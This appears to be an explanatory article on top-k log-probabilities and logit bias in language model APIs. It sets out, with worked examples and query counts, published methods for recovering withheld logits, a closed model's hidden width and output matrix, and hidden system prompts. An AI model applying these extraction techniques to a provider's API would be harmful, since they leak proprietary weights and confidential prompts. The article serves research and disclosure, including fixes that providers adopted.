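# Top-k Log-Probabilities and Logit Bias in Language Model APIs

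## What an API can reveal about each next token

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word. Before writing each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can produce. Most users never see these probabilities. They receive only text, through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send a prompt to a model on a company's servers and get a reply.

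Some APIs also return top-k log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities of the k most likely tokens at each position, and withhold the rest. Logit bias is a setting that lets the user make chosen tokens more or less likely. Both matter mostly for closed models, whose developers keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) private. Anyone can download an open-weight model and read every probability it computes, but the user of a closed model sees only what the provider returns. With only a few log-probabilities per token, researchers and developers have judged how confident a model is, detected unannounced changes to it, and even worked out the width of its internal layers. Providers have since cut back on what they return.

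### From internal vector to next token

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the structure of a language model in one line:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W \cdot g(x))$$

Here x is the text so far, meaning the prompt plus whatever the model has already written. The function g, which is nearly the whole network, turns the text into an internal vector of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The output matrix W turns that vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The vector is much shorter than the list of logits. Models in Meta's open-weight LLaMA family have widths from 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000.

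Logits can be any size, including negative, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them. If token i has logit z_i, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1. The server then samples one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next position.

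In a toy vocabulary of five tokens, A to E, the logits are 4, 3, 2, 0 and -1. Their exponentials sum to about 83.44, which gives the following values.

| Token | Logit | Exponential of the logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 54.60 | 0.654 | -0.424 |
| B | 3 | 20.09 | 0.241 | -1.424 |
| C | 2 | 7.39 | 0.089 | -2.424 |
| D | 0 | 1.00 | 0.012 | -4.424 |
| E | -1 | 0.37 | 0.004 | -5.424 |

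The last column is the log-probability (or logprob), the natural logarithm of the probability. Taking logarithms on both sides of the softmax formula gives

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

so every log-probability is the token's logit minus the same number, here 4.424. Gaps between tokens carry over exactly: A is one unit above B in both columns. The overall level is lost, though. Logits of 104, 103, 102, 100 and 99 would produce the same five probabilities, a property of softmax that Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) illustrate in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Someone with the full list of log-probabilities therefore has the logits too, up to one unknown constant.

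A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and less likely tokens have negative values. The scale is convenient because the log-probability of a passage is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, as OpenAI explains in its developer guide *Using logprobs* (2023). The company's API reference, *Create chat completion*, contains a sample reply, "Hello! How can I assist you today?", with a log-probability for each of its nine tokens. They add up to about -0.407, so the whole reply had a probability of about 0.67.

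Users can often adjust the odds before the draw. One way is the temperature, T, which divides every logit:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature (T) of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the toy vocabulary, a temperature of 2 flattens them, lowering A to 0.456 and raising E to 0.037, while a temperature of 0.5 raises A to 0.867. As T approaches 0, the server always picks A. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) defines log-probabilities at T = 1. Under that definition, the temperature affects which token is chosen but does not change the log-probabilities at that position.

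Logit bias is more selective. The user names some tokens and gives each a number b_i, which the server adds to that token's logit:

$$p_i' = \frac{e^{z_i + b_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + b_j}}$$

with b equal to zero for every token the user leaves alone. A bias of b multiplies a token's odds against any unbiased token by e^b. Adding 2 to C, for example, lifts its logit to 4, level with A, and the two then have a probability of 0.418 each.

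### What a top-k list shows and hides

Suppose an API returns the log-probabilities of the top two tokens. For the toy vocabulary, it returns -0.424 for A and -1.424 for B. These correspond to probabilities of 0.654 and 0.241, so all the other tokens together have a probability of about 0.105. The user can't tell from this output how that remainder is divided. Most of it could belong to one token, as it does here with C, or it could be spread over the hundred thousand tokens of a real vocabulary. No hidden token can be more likely than B, the last token listed, or have a probability greater than the whole remainder, which is the tighter limit here.

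The amount of probability that stays hidden depends heavily on the prompt. In the first position of OpenAI's sample reply, "Hello" has a log-probability of -0.317 and "Hi" has -1.319, which leaves less than half a percent for all other tokens. The sample names a recent model, gpt-6-sol, but its timestamp is from December 2023, so it is better read as an illustration of the format than as a measurement of that model. In OpenAI's developer guide, gpt-4o-mini sorted a headline about a tennis champion's orchestra debut into one of four categories. It gave "Art" 97.23% and "Sports" 1.39%, with the remaining 1.38% unseen.

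The entries on the list are tokens, not words, so a short list may contain fewer real alternatives than entries, and a word's probability can be split among several entries. In the sample reply, the most likely token is a question mark, and the second most likely is a question mark with a line break attached. Some lists in the developer guide contain the same word twice, presumably because the vocabulary includes it with and without a leading space.

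Finlayson and colleagues think APIs probably don't return the full next-token distribution because it is large and expensive to send. Perhaps providers also want to prevent abuse, they suggest, since full distributions contain a lot of information and others can use them to train copies of the model.

OpenAI lets the user request between 0 and 20 top log-probabilities per position, though the API may return fewer than requested. The user can also set a bias from -100 to 100 for each token. According to OpenAI, values between -1 and 1 should shift a token's likelihood, while values like -100 or 100 should ban the token or force it. When the token drawn is not among the 20 likeliest, the API returns the placeholder -9999.0 as its log-probability. A program that averages log-probabilities without checking for this placeholder will give meaningless results. The toy vocabulary would trigger the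 placeholder in roughly one draw out of ten if the cut-off were two instead of 20.

A model may not accept every parameter in the documentation. OpenAI warns that support can differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This also affects parameters other than those for log-probabilities. In a later version of the reference, OpenAI notes that newer models reject any explicit value for the number of replies, even 1. A developer therefore has to try the request on the model in question.

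### Levels of access

Access to a model can range from its text output alone to its weights, and top-k output falls between the two. The table shows what each level of access reveals for the toy vocabulary at a position where the model outputs A.

| Access | What the user sees | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | A | The user can estimate probabilities only by sampling the same prompt many times. |
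| The sampled token's log-probability | A at -0.424 | One request now shows how likely the chosen token was. |
| Top-k, with k = 2 | A at -0.424, B at -1.424 | The leading alternatives become visible, including those the draw passed over. |
| Top-k with logit bias | A list of two, after the user has shifted some logits | The user can steer the output and, if the returned values reflect the bias, bring hidden tokens onto the list. |
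| Scoring access | E at -5.424, if the user's own text has E here | The user gets a value for any text, however unlikely the model finds it. |
| Full distributions | All five log-probabilities | Nothing about the next-token probabilities remains hidden. |
| Weights | The logits, the internal vector and W | The user can run, inspect and retrain the model. |

The order is approximate, since an API could offer scoring without logit bias or the reverse. The condition in the fourth row is important because methods for recovering withheld scores relied on it. In the APIs that Carlini and colleagues studied, the server added the bias before the softmax and returned log-probabilities from the biased distribution. OpenAI's current description covers only the bias's effect on sampling. A provider can apply the bias when sampling but return log-probabilities computed without it.

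Scoring access differs from the levels above it in who chooses the tokens. The user submits a finished text of n tokens, and the model computes the probability of each token given the ones before it:

$$\log p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Scoring lets a researcher compare two candidate answers word for word, or measure how predictable a document is to the model, without having the model generate the text. A top-k list can replace scoring only if every token in the text is among the k most likely at its position. In the toy example, a top-2 list shows only that the probability of E is at most 0.105, while the true value is 0.004.

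### Limits of the returned values

Chat APIs with top-k output generally don't score text that the user supplies. OpenAI's returns log-probabilities only for the tokens in the model's message, not for those in the prompt, so a user cannot paste in a paragraph and get the probability the model assigns to it.

For reasoning models, the log-probabilities that an API returns usually leave out the hidden reasoning. OpenAI's newer Responses API lets developers request log-probabilities for the assistant's messages, while the reasoning tokens are available in encrypted form. The log-probability of an answer is therefore conditional on reasoning that the user cannot read. The answer token may have a probability close to 1 even if the model alternated between two answers for a thousand tokens before settling on one.

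The log-probabilities also vary between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks in August 2025, and the log-probability of each token fluctuated around its average. OpenAI's seed parameter, now deprecated, is meant to make sampling repeatable, but the company does not guarantee identical results.

The root of the problem is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect its result: 0.1 + 10^20 - 10^20 comes out as 0 if the computer works from left to right, and as 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the variation to batching. A server processes requests from several users together, and its routines split up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which depends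 on traffic. An identical set of requests would give identical results, but users can't control what others send. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives the same account. Hardware also contributes, since successive requests may go to different graphics processors (GPUs). Another common explanation combines rounding with the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel threads finish. Thinking Machines Lab considers this incomplete, because its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time.

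Small differences in the logits can lead to different texts. Thinking Machines Lab asked an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely token, and got 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". When the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. These routines were slower in a separate test with a smaller model, where the best version took 42 seconds to do a job that took 26 seconds on standard software.

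*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much token probabilities vary across repeated runs. It tested four open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of processor, running each configuration 50 times. For about 90% of the top-10 tokens, the probability varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and for about 1% the range reached 5 points. The noise in the logits was similar for all tokens, but softmax reduces its effect when a probability is close to 0 or 1, so the variation was significant only for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. The variation grew with batch size and hardly differed between models or processors. Each run used a single processor, so the variation may well be greater in large commercial services.

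Noise in an unlikely token's logit can noticeably change its log-probability while barely changing its probability. In the toy vocabulary, if noise raises E's logit by 0.1, its probability rises only from 0.0044 to 0.0049, but its log-probability rises by almost the full 0.1. The same noise in A's logit raises A's probability from 0.654 to 0.677 and its log-probability by only 0.03. Chauvin and colleagues deal with the noise by treating every returned value as a sample from a distribution and averaging over repeated requests.

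## Logit bias: steering output and recovering withheld scores

To keep a word out of a model's output, a developer can give its token a logit bias of -100. In a help article, OpenAI demonstrates this on the prompt "Once upon a", which a model will very likely continue with "time". The vocabulary has separate tokens for "time" with and without a leading space, so the example bans both. The model then continues with "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary".

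After one token is banned, a model can still spell the same word with other tokens. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, a post about the text-adventure game AI Dungeon, asks GPT-3 for the capital of France and lowers the score of " Paris". GPT-3 can still write variants that begin with the token " par", so the post lowers that token's score too, and GPT-3 then answers that France is a country. AI Dungeon used logit bias to let players ban words from their stories.

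### Boosting words and choosing among labels

Positive biases take more trial and error. OpenAI's article gives the example of a microwave recipe site whose generated text should include the word "microwave". A bias of 1 often failed to produce the word and a bias of 10 produced it too often, so the final setting was 5. Biases of 1, 5 and 10 multiply the word's odds by about 2.7, 148 and 22,000. If the word had a probability of 0.1% at some position, these biases would raise it to 0.27%, 13% and 96%.

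Developers also use logit bias for classification. If every label is a single token, the developer adds a bias of 100 to each label and asks for one token of output, so the model can hardly choose anything else. All labels receive the same bias, so the odds between them don't change. If the labels in the five-token example are B and D, with logits of 3 and 0, the biased probabilities are 0.953 for B, 0.047 for D, and practically zero for the other three tokens. A developer who was moving products from OpenAI to Google's Gemini API described this use, along with banning words, in a forum post titled *We need a logit_bias parameter*. Gemini had no such setting, and someone in the thread promised to raise it with the product team.

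If the returned log-probabilities reflect the bias, the developer can also read the probability of a label that would otherwise fall outside the top k. With k = 2, the five-token example normally shows only A and B. Adding 10 to both C and D puts them at the top of the list, with log-probabilities of -0.127 and -2.127. These differ by 2, just as the original logits do, so C is about seven times as likely as D.

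Such figures describe a forced choice, so they can overstate the model's confidence. In the example above, labels B and D together had only a quarter of the probability before the bias, while A alone had 65%. Reporting B at 95% hides the fact that the model would usually have written something else. Low total probability on the labels may mean that the prompt is unclear or that no label fits, so it helps to check this total before applying the bias.

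### Limits of a fixed bias

A bias applies to individual tokens, but many labels consist of several. If two labels start with the same token, the scores at the first position can't distinguish them. Boosting every token of every label doesn't solve this, because the model can then combine the tokens in any order, and it may never stop if the developer forgets to boost the token that ends the reply. The probability of a two-token label is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of its second token given the first. AI21's *Logit bias* documentation describes a partial workaround. The company's vocabulary had tokens that covered several words, such as "a box of", and users specified tokens by their text instead of by number, though they had to take care with spaces.

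OpenAI's logit bias setting identifies tokens by number, and the numbering depends on the model's vocabulary. The "Once upon a" example calls gpt-3.5-turbo, but according to a forum post, *Feedback on OpenAI API Documentation*, its token numbers belong to the GPT-3 vocabulary. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 number the two forms of "time" differently, so a developer who copies the example would ban two unrelated tokens without any warning. The API does reject numbers that are too high. In the thread *Gpt4o logit_bias maximum value is too low?*, it rejected token 112251 because the largest number it accepted was 100257.

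The bias also stays the same throughout the response. If a word has a probability of one in a million at most positions, a bias of 10 raises this to about 2.2%, so the word would turn up roughly once every 46 tokens, whether or not it fits.

Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, tested how well a fixed bias works when an algorithm chooses it. They sampled a model's solutions to training problems and counted how often each token occurred in correct ones, weighting each occurrence by the inverse of the probability the model had given it. They then smoothed the weighted counts, took their logarithms, and subtracted the average of those logarithms over the vocabulary to get each token's bias. The method requires the log-probability of each sampled token but no access to the model's weights.

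The gains were small. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.1% on MATH, which contains competition mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, it rose from 33.9% to 34.8%, well within the margin of error. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but this was measured on only 45 questions. With a different reward, the method shortened the model's answers on MATH from an average of 941 tokens to 864, while conventional fine-tuning shortened them to 466.

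The learned bias favored digits, signals to finish and the layout of correct solutions, and it discouraged restating the question. It couldn't steer the model to the right theorem, which depends on the problem. In Cohen and colleagues' theory, each position has an ideal correction to the logits, and a fixed bias can match these corrections only if they differ between tokens by the same amounts at every position. This is roughly true for formatting but not for reasoning.

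The method would also exceed a limit on OpenAI's API, which accepted biases for at most 300 tokens per request when Carlini and colleagues studied it. Cohen and colleagues learned a bias for each of about 128,000 tokens. Even the 1.3% of tokens with biases at least five times the median size, about 1,700 tokens, would exceed the limit. Cohen and colleagues ran their experiments on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models that lets the user adjust all the logits.

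Developers now often use structured outputs instead of logit bias to force a format or a label. The developer supplies a schema, such as a list of permitted labels or the fields of a JSON record, and at each position the server rules out the tokens that could not lead to a valid reply. The permitted tokens change as the reply grows, so labels can have any length, and the developer doesn't need to know any token numbers. Developers can still use logit bias alongside an output format. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer requested JSON and also banned the tokens that wrap it in a code block, but reported that on gpt-5-chat-latest the bias worked only at a temperature of 0 or 1. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through Azure, listed logit bias among the settings that reasoning models did not support.

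A schema cannot replace logit bias when a developer wants to make a word somewhat more likely or keep one word out of otherwise free text. It also does not show the probability the model gave a label before the server ruled out the alternatives.

### Recovering a score outside the top k

Boosting a label to read its probability works for any token in the vocabulary. Let i be a token outside the top k, and let R be a reference token that the user leaves alone, usually the most likely one. The user adds a bias B to token i, large enough to bring it onto the list. If S is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits after the bias, the API returns

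$$y_i = z_i + B - \log S, \qquad y_R = z_R - \log S$$

The user doesn't know S, but it is the same in both values, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

In the five-token example with k = 2, a bias of 10 raises E's logit from -1 to 9. The API then returns log-probabilities of -0.010 for E and -5.010 for A. The difference is 5, and subtracting the bias of 10 leaves -5, so E's original logit is 5 below A's. A request without the bias gives A a log-probability of -0.424. E's original log-probability is therefore -0.424 - 5 = -5.424, which matches the value computed from the full list of logits.

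Repeating this for every token gives the full distribution at that position. Finlayson and colleagues use the same relation in their numerically stable method. Carlini and colleagues also use it, but their printed formula has the wrong sign in front of B.

The method stopped working on OpenAI's API after Carlini and colleagues reported their findings to the company, which then kept logit bias from affecting the returned log-probabilities.

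### How many requests a full distribution takes

One request can bias several tokens. If the API returns the top k tokens, k - 1 of them can be biased tokens returned alongside the reference token, so recovering scores for a vocabulary of v tokens takes v/(k - 1) requests. With 100,000 tokens and k = 5, that is 25,000 requests for a single position in a text.

Dropping the reference token saves a fifth of these requests. The user biases k tokens at once, and Finlayson and colleagues show that the original probability of each is

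$$p_i = \frac{p_i'}{e^{B}\left(1 - \sum_j p_j'\right) + \sum_j p_j'}$$

where p' stands for the returned probabilities and the sums run over the k biased tokens. This takes v/k requests, or 20,000 in the same case. The trouble lies in the term in parentheses, which is the share of probability left for all the unbiased tokens. If the user adds 100 to D and E in the five-token example, A, B and C together keep a share of about 2 × 10^-42. Standard 64-bit arithmetic can't distinguish 1 minus such a number from 1, so the term comes out as zero or as rounding noise. A smaller bias helps, but it may fail to bring the tokens onto the list.

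Both methods require identical requests to return identical replies, which OpenAI's API did not do. Finlayson and colleagues modeled the API as picking at random among n slightly different versions of the distribution. They leave the two most likely tokens unbiased. The gap between these tokens' log-probabilities is the same in every reply from one version but differs between versions, so it can be used to sort the replies by version. This leaves room for k - 2 biased tokens per request and takes about nv/(k - 2) requests on average, or 133,000 with four versions.

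An API might return the log-probability of the top token only. A reference token is then no use, because the user never sees two values at once. Carlini and colleagues recover scores even under a harsher rule, stricter than they expect of any real API, where the only biases allowed are 0 and -1. Lowering a hidden token by 1 makes the top token very slightly more likely. If y is the top token's log-probability before the change and y' is its value afterwards, the hidden token's original probability is

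$$p_i = \frac{1 - e^{\,y - y'}}{1 - 1/e}$$

In the five-token example, lowering E's logit by 1 raises A's log-probability from -0.4241 to -0.4213, which gives the correct probability of 0.0044 for E. The method's weakness is that this change is so small. For a token with a probability of one in a million, A's log-probability would change by only 0.0000006, and any rounding or noise in the returned value would hide it.

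Someone who needs distributions for many different texts can reduce the number of requests further. Carlini and colleagues put a large bias on one token so that the model keeps repeating it, and a smaller bias on four others so that they appear in the top-k list at each position. Each repetition lengthens the text by one token, so a single request for m tokens reveals four scores for each of m texts.

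### Recovery from the chosen token alone

*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed that a user can recover log-probabilities from an API that accepts a logit bias but returns only the chosen token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the token with the highest logit, so the smallest bias that makes the model pick token i equals the gap between its logit and that of the top token. The user finds this bias by binary search, halving the range of possible values with each request.

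For instance, suppose E needs a bias of 5 to match A's score. Starting from a range of 0 to 100, the user tries 50, and E scores higher. E also scores higher at 25, 12.5 and 6.25, but at 3.125 A does, so the required bias lies between 3.125 and 6.25. After ten requests, the range is 4.98 to 5.08.

Each request halves the range, so narrowing it from width B to width ε takes log₂(B/ε) requests per token. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, with a range of 100 and a precision of one millionth, would take 800,000 requests. That figure comes from a base-10 logarithm, which gives 8 requests per token. Binary search requires base 2, which gives nearly 27, so the correct total is about 2.7 million.

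Carlini and colleagues reduced this by biasing many tokens in the same request. The winning token's biased score must be at least as high as every other token's, so one reply bounds many gaps between logits. In the five-token example, suppose the user adds 2 to B, 1 to C, 3 to D and 4 to E. If B wins, the user learns that B's logit is at most 2 below A's, at most 1 below C's, at least 1 above D's and at least 2 above E's. An algorithm combines the inequalities from many requests to narrow the range of possible values for each logit. The most efficient version chooses the biases so that every token has a similar chance of winning, since the user learns little from a predictable winner.

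The table gives the precision Carlini and colleagues measured, as the number of binary digits on which the recovered and true logits agree. The last column is their queries per logit multiplied by 100,000, the assumed number of tokens in the vocabulary.

| Method | Log-probabilities returned | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | Queries for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tokens and a reference | Top 5 | 23.0 | 0.25 | 25,000 |
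| Five tokens, no reference | Top 5 | 11.5 | 0.64 | 64,000 |
| Bias of -1 on a hidden token | Top 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 100,000 |
| Binary search, one token at a time | None | 7.2 | 10.0 | 1,000,000 |
| Many tokens at once | None | 15.7 | 5.4 | 540,000 |
| Many tokens, balanced chances | None | 18.0 | 3.7 | 370,000 |

The reference method uses the fewest queries and is the most precise, recovering almost all of the 24 significant bits in a standard 32-bit number. Biasing five tokens without a reference should need only 0.2 queries per logit, but the numerical problems made it necessary to repeat requests with adjusted biases. Binary search appears to need fewer queries here than in the estimate of 2.7 million because it stopped at a much lower precision.

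Hiding the log-probabilities thus raises the number of requests about fifteenfold, if one compares the best method on each side, and costs five bits of precision. It doesn't prevent recovery. There is a limit to how much further the cost can fall, though. With at most 300 biased tokens per request, a reply names one of about 300 candidates and so carries at most log₂(300), or 8.2, bits of information. Dividing the information in one logit by this figure gives a minimum number of queries per logit:

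$$\frac{\log_2(B/\varepsilon)}{\log_2(300)}$$

For a range of 100 and 18 bits of precision, the minimum is about 3.0, while Carlini and colleagues achieved 3.7. Their calculation of the minimum assumes that logits are spread evenly over the range. Real logits probably cluster, and a method that exploited this might need fewer queries.

The size of the permitted bias also limits which tokens can be moved to the top. If a token's logit is more than 100 below the top token's, a bias of 100 can't make it the top token. Also lowering the top tokens' logits can close a gap of at most 200. For most models, with the prompts Carlini and colleagues used, every token's logit was within 100 of the top token's.

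Morris and colleagues wanted full distributions to reconstruct hidden prompts, such as the instructions a company places before a user's message. The next-token distribution retains a lot of information about earlier text. In one experiment, they replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia passages and compared the distributions before and after. Far from the replaced word, the most likely tokens hardly changed, but small differences persisted among the unlikely tokens, which a top-k list leaves out.

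They then trained a model with 222 million parameters to reconstruct a prompt from the distribution it produced. Given distributions from the chat version of Llama-2 7B, the model reproduced 23% of test prompts exactly, while a comparable model that saw only the text of the reply reproduced none. The rate fell on prompts from other sources, to 8% for coding instructions and 7% for a set of human-written requests to an assistant. Tricking the chat version into repeating its prompt never produced an exact copy. On the version without chat training, the best trick recovered 37% of prompts exactly, compared with 27% from distributions. No prompt was longer than 64 tokens. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so at 3.7 queries per logit, obtaining one distribution would take about 118,000 requests.

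### Rounding and the missing constant

These methods recover the differences between logits but not their overall level, which no choice of biases could reveal in exact arithmetic. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that adding biases in floating-point arithmetic does reveal it.

This happens because the gap between neighboring numbers that a computer can store in the usual 32-bit format doubles at every power of two, so the computer rounds large numbers more coarsely than small ones. When a server adds a bias to a logit, it rounds the sum, and the rounding error depends on how large the original logit was. Two sets of logits with identical probabilities can therefore lead to different tokens under the same bias.

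Chen and Gong's method recovers the exact logits of two tokens in at most 52 requests, using only the tokens the server chooses. It also determines which of the two the server picks in a tie. One exact logit, combined with the gaps between logits, gives every logit in the vocabulary. The guarantee holds if the server always picks the highest-scoring token, the logits don't change between requests, and the sender knows their approximate range.

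The range matters in practice. Chen and Gong tested 11 open-weight models, with 14 million to 4 billion parameters, on 64 prompts each. They chose one range per model in advance, using other prompts. The method recovered the logits exactly in all 504 cases that fell within the range. In the 200 cases outside it, the method returned wrong values 103 times and no values 97 times. A more elaborate version searches several ranges, cross-checks the results and switches to other tokens if necessary. On saved logits from the same prompts, it succeeded in 632 of 704 cases and returned no wrong values.

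They also tested the elaborate version on vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, three widely used open-source programs for serving models. With the small model Qwen3-0.6B, it recovered exact logits for all 128 prompts on each program, using an average of about 119 requests per prompt.

The overall level of the logits doesn't affect the output distribution, but it matters for copying the output matrix, because one component of the matrix affects only that level. Chen and Gong recovered the complete output matrix of a tiny model with a 512-token vocabulary, up to a change of coordinates, from chosen tokens alone. They used about 14,300 token choices per prompt, almost all of them to measure the gaps between logits. The new step, measuring the overall level, took about 1.8% of the total.

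Chen and Gong ran all the servers themselves and did not measure how common the leak is in commercial services. Recovery may be harder on shared servers, because their logits vary slightly with traffic. When Chen and Gong repeated the recovery at batch sizes of 1 and 4, it succeeded on all 16 prompts at both sizes, but the exact logits differed between the two sizes for 15 of the prompts. If the batch size changed partway through a recovery, the logits being recovered could change too.

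The proposed fix is to subtract the largest logit from all the logits before adding the bias. The top token then always starts at 0, so the later rounding no longer depends on the logits' original level. Many programs already subtract the maximum when they compute the softmax, but only after the bias has been added and the result rounded. Chen and Gong compared the two orders on sets of logits that differed only in their level. Without the fix, these sets led to different tokens in 2,578 of 38,968 comparisons. Subtracting the maximum before adding the bias eliminated all of these differences, while subtracting it afterwards eliminated none.

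Ordinary users would hardly notice the change. It never altered the chosen token across 9,216 randomly generated bias settings. When Chen and Gong set the bias to make two tokens' scores almost equal, the change altered 369 of 3,168 choices, and in all 369 cases the original scores had been tied after rounding. Chen and Gong are preparing reports for the maintainers of all three programs.

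## Recovering a model's hidden dimension and output layer

The output matrix W computes all v logits from only h internal numbers, where h is the model's width, so a full list of logits contains far fewer independent numbers than entries. A user who has recovered enough full lists can therefore work out h and most of W.

### Three tokens and one internal number

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and h = 1, so its internal vector is a single number g. The output matrix is a column of three numbers, say 3, 1 and -1. A prompt that leads to g = 1 gives the logits 3, 1 and -1, and one that leads to g = 2 gives 6, 2 and -2. In a three-dimensional plot, all the outputs lie on one straight line through the origin. Anyone who knows the line can work out all three logits from the first one.

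The second token can never be the most likely, because its logit always lies between the other two. Finlayson and colleagues note that real models may also have tokens that can never be the most likely, and that users could find these tokens from the outputs alone.

With h = 2 the outputs would lie on a plane, and in general they lie in an h-dimensional subspace of the v-dimensional space of logits. Finlayson and colleagues call this subspace the model's image. Carlini and colleagues put the same fact as a lemma. Let the columns of a matrix Q be the logit lists for n prompts, and let the columns of H be the corresponding internal vectors. Then

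$$Q = W H, \qquad \mathrm{rank}(Q) \le h$$

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Q has rank at most h, because W has only h columns and a product cannot have a higher rank than either factor. The rank is exactly h if W and H both have rank h. It could be lower if the prompts covered only some of the internal directions or if some columns of W were redundant, but both are unlikely in a large model with varied prompts.

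To find the width h, the user collects logit lists until new ones stop raising the rank of the matrix they form. The lists can cover any set of more than h tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. For a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, this reduces the number of scores needed for each prompt by about 96%.

Once the user knows the image, later recoveries take fewer requests, because h scores from a list determine the rest. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that recovering a full distribution from a model like GPT-3.5-turbo would then take about 800 requests instead of 20,000.

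### Counting dimensions in rounded numbers

Rounding errors make every column slightly independent of the others, so an exact calculation of the rank would simply return the number of prompts. Carlini and colleagues use singular value decomposition instead. It finds perpendicular directions in the data and gives each one a singular value, which measures how strongly the columns extend in that direction. Directions that come from the model have large singular values, while those that come from rounding have tiny ones. With the values sorted from largest to smallest, the estimated width is the position of the largest ratio between neighbors:

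$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_i \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_{i+1}}$$

Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a width of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, all the singular values are large, so there is no drop. With more prompts, the number of large values stays at 2,048. They also found the same width for LLaMA 7B, with the same number of queries, when they stored its weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16.

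### Centering the log-probabilities

APIs return log-probabilities, which equal the logits minus a constant that differs from prompt to prompt. This varying constant can add a dimension. In the three-token model, g = 1 gives log-probabilities of -0.143, -2.143 and -4.143, and g = 2 gives -0.018, -4.018 and -8.018. Neither list is a multiple of the other, so they span a plane, and the width would appear to be 2.

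Subtracting each list's own average removes the constant:

$$\log p_i - \frac{1}{v}\sum_j \log p_j = z_i - \frac{1}{v}\sum_j z_j$$

The two lists become 2, 0, -2 and 4, 0, -4, which lie on one line again.

Centering also subtracts the average from each column of W, and Chen and Gong's rounding method restores these averages. In their small test model, the typical error per weight was about a millionth or less after they matched the coordinates.

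### Why the output matrix keeps an unknown factor

The singular value decomposition also gives an estimate of the output matrix. It splits Q into three factors, UΣVᵀ, and the first two, cut down to the h largest singular values, satisfy

$$U\Sigma = W G$$

where G is an unknown h-by-h matrix. In the three-token model, G is a single number. A column of 6, 2 and -2 with an internal number of 1 gives the same logits as a column of 3, 1 and -1 with an internal number of 2, so the outputs can't show which column the model uses. In general, for any invertible matrix S,

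$$W g = (W S^{-1})(S g)$$

If the earlier layers can produce Sg in place of g, two models with different output matrices behave identically. Carlini and colleagues prove that such pairs of models exist for all common transformer designs. Most of these designs normalize, or rescale, the internal vector just before the output matrix. For those designs, S must be a rotation or reflection in the proof.

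Normalization also helps narrow down G. It places the internal vectors on a sphere, which the output matrix stretches into an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's shape shows how much stretching occurred, which leaves about h²/2 unknown numbers instead of h². However, the computing time grows with the sixth power of h, and Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the method only on a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. If a provider stores its weights in 4 or 8 bits, perhaps only one choice of G would give a matrix whose values are all permitted. Finding it is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known for all cases.

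The output matrix is a small part of the model. In LLaMA 7B, it has about 131 million entries, or 2% of the parameters. Carlini and colleagues doubt that their method could extend to a second layer, because it relies on the last step being linear and fails with even one nonlinear step.

### Results on open and closed models

Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on six open-weight models. For five of them, the estimated width was exact or one too low: 1,599 for GPT-2 XL (actual width 1,600), 2,047 for Pythia-1.4B (2,048), 4,096 for both Pythia-6.9B and LLaMA 7B, and 8,192 for LLaMA 65B. They attributed the missing dimension in Pythia-1.4B to its type of normalization.

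The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a nominal width of 768 but an estimated width of 757. The estimate was lower because the model's internal vectors varied in only 757 directions over 10,000 queries at the default precision. At a higher precision, all 768 directions appeared, but about a dozen were much weaker than the rest. The method therefore measures how many dimensions a model effectively uses, which can be fewer than it was designed to have.

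The recovered output matrices were also accurate. Once the coordinates were matched, the typical error per weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialized matrix.

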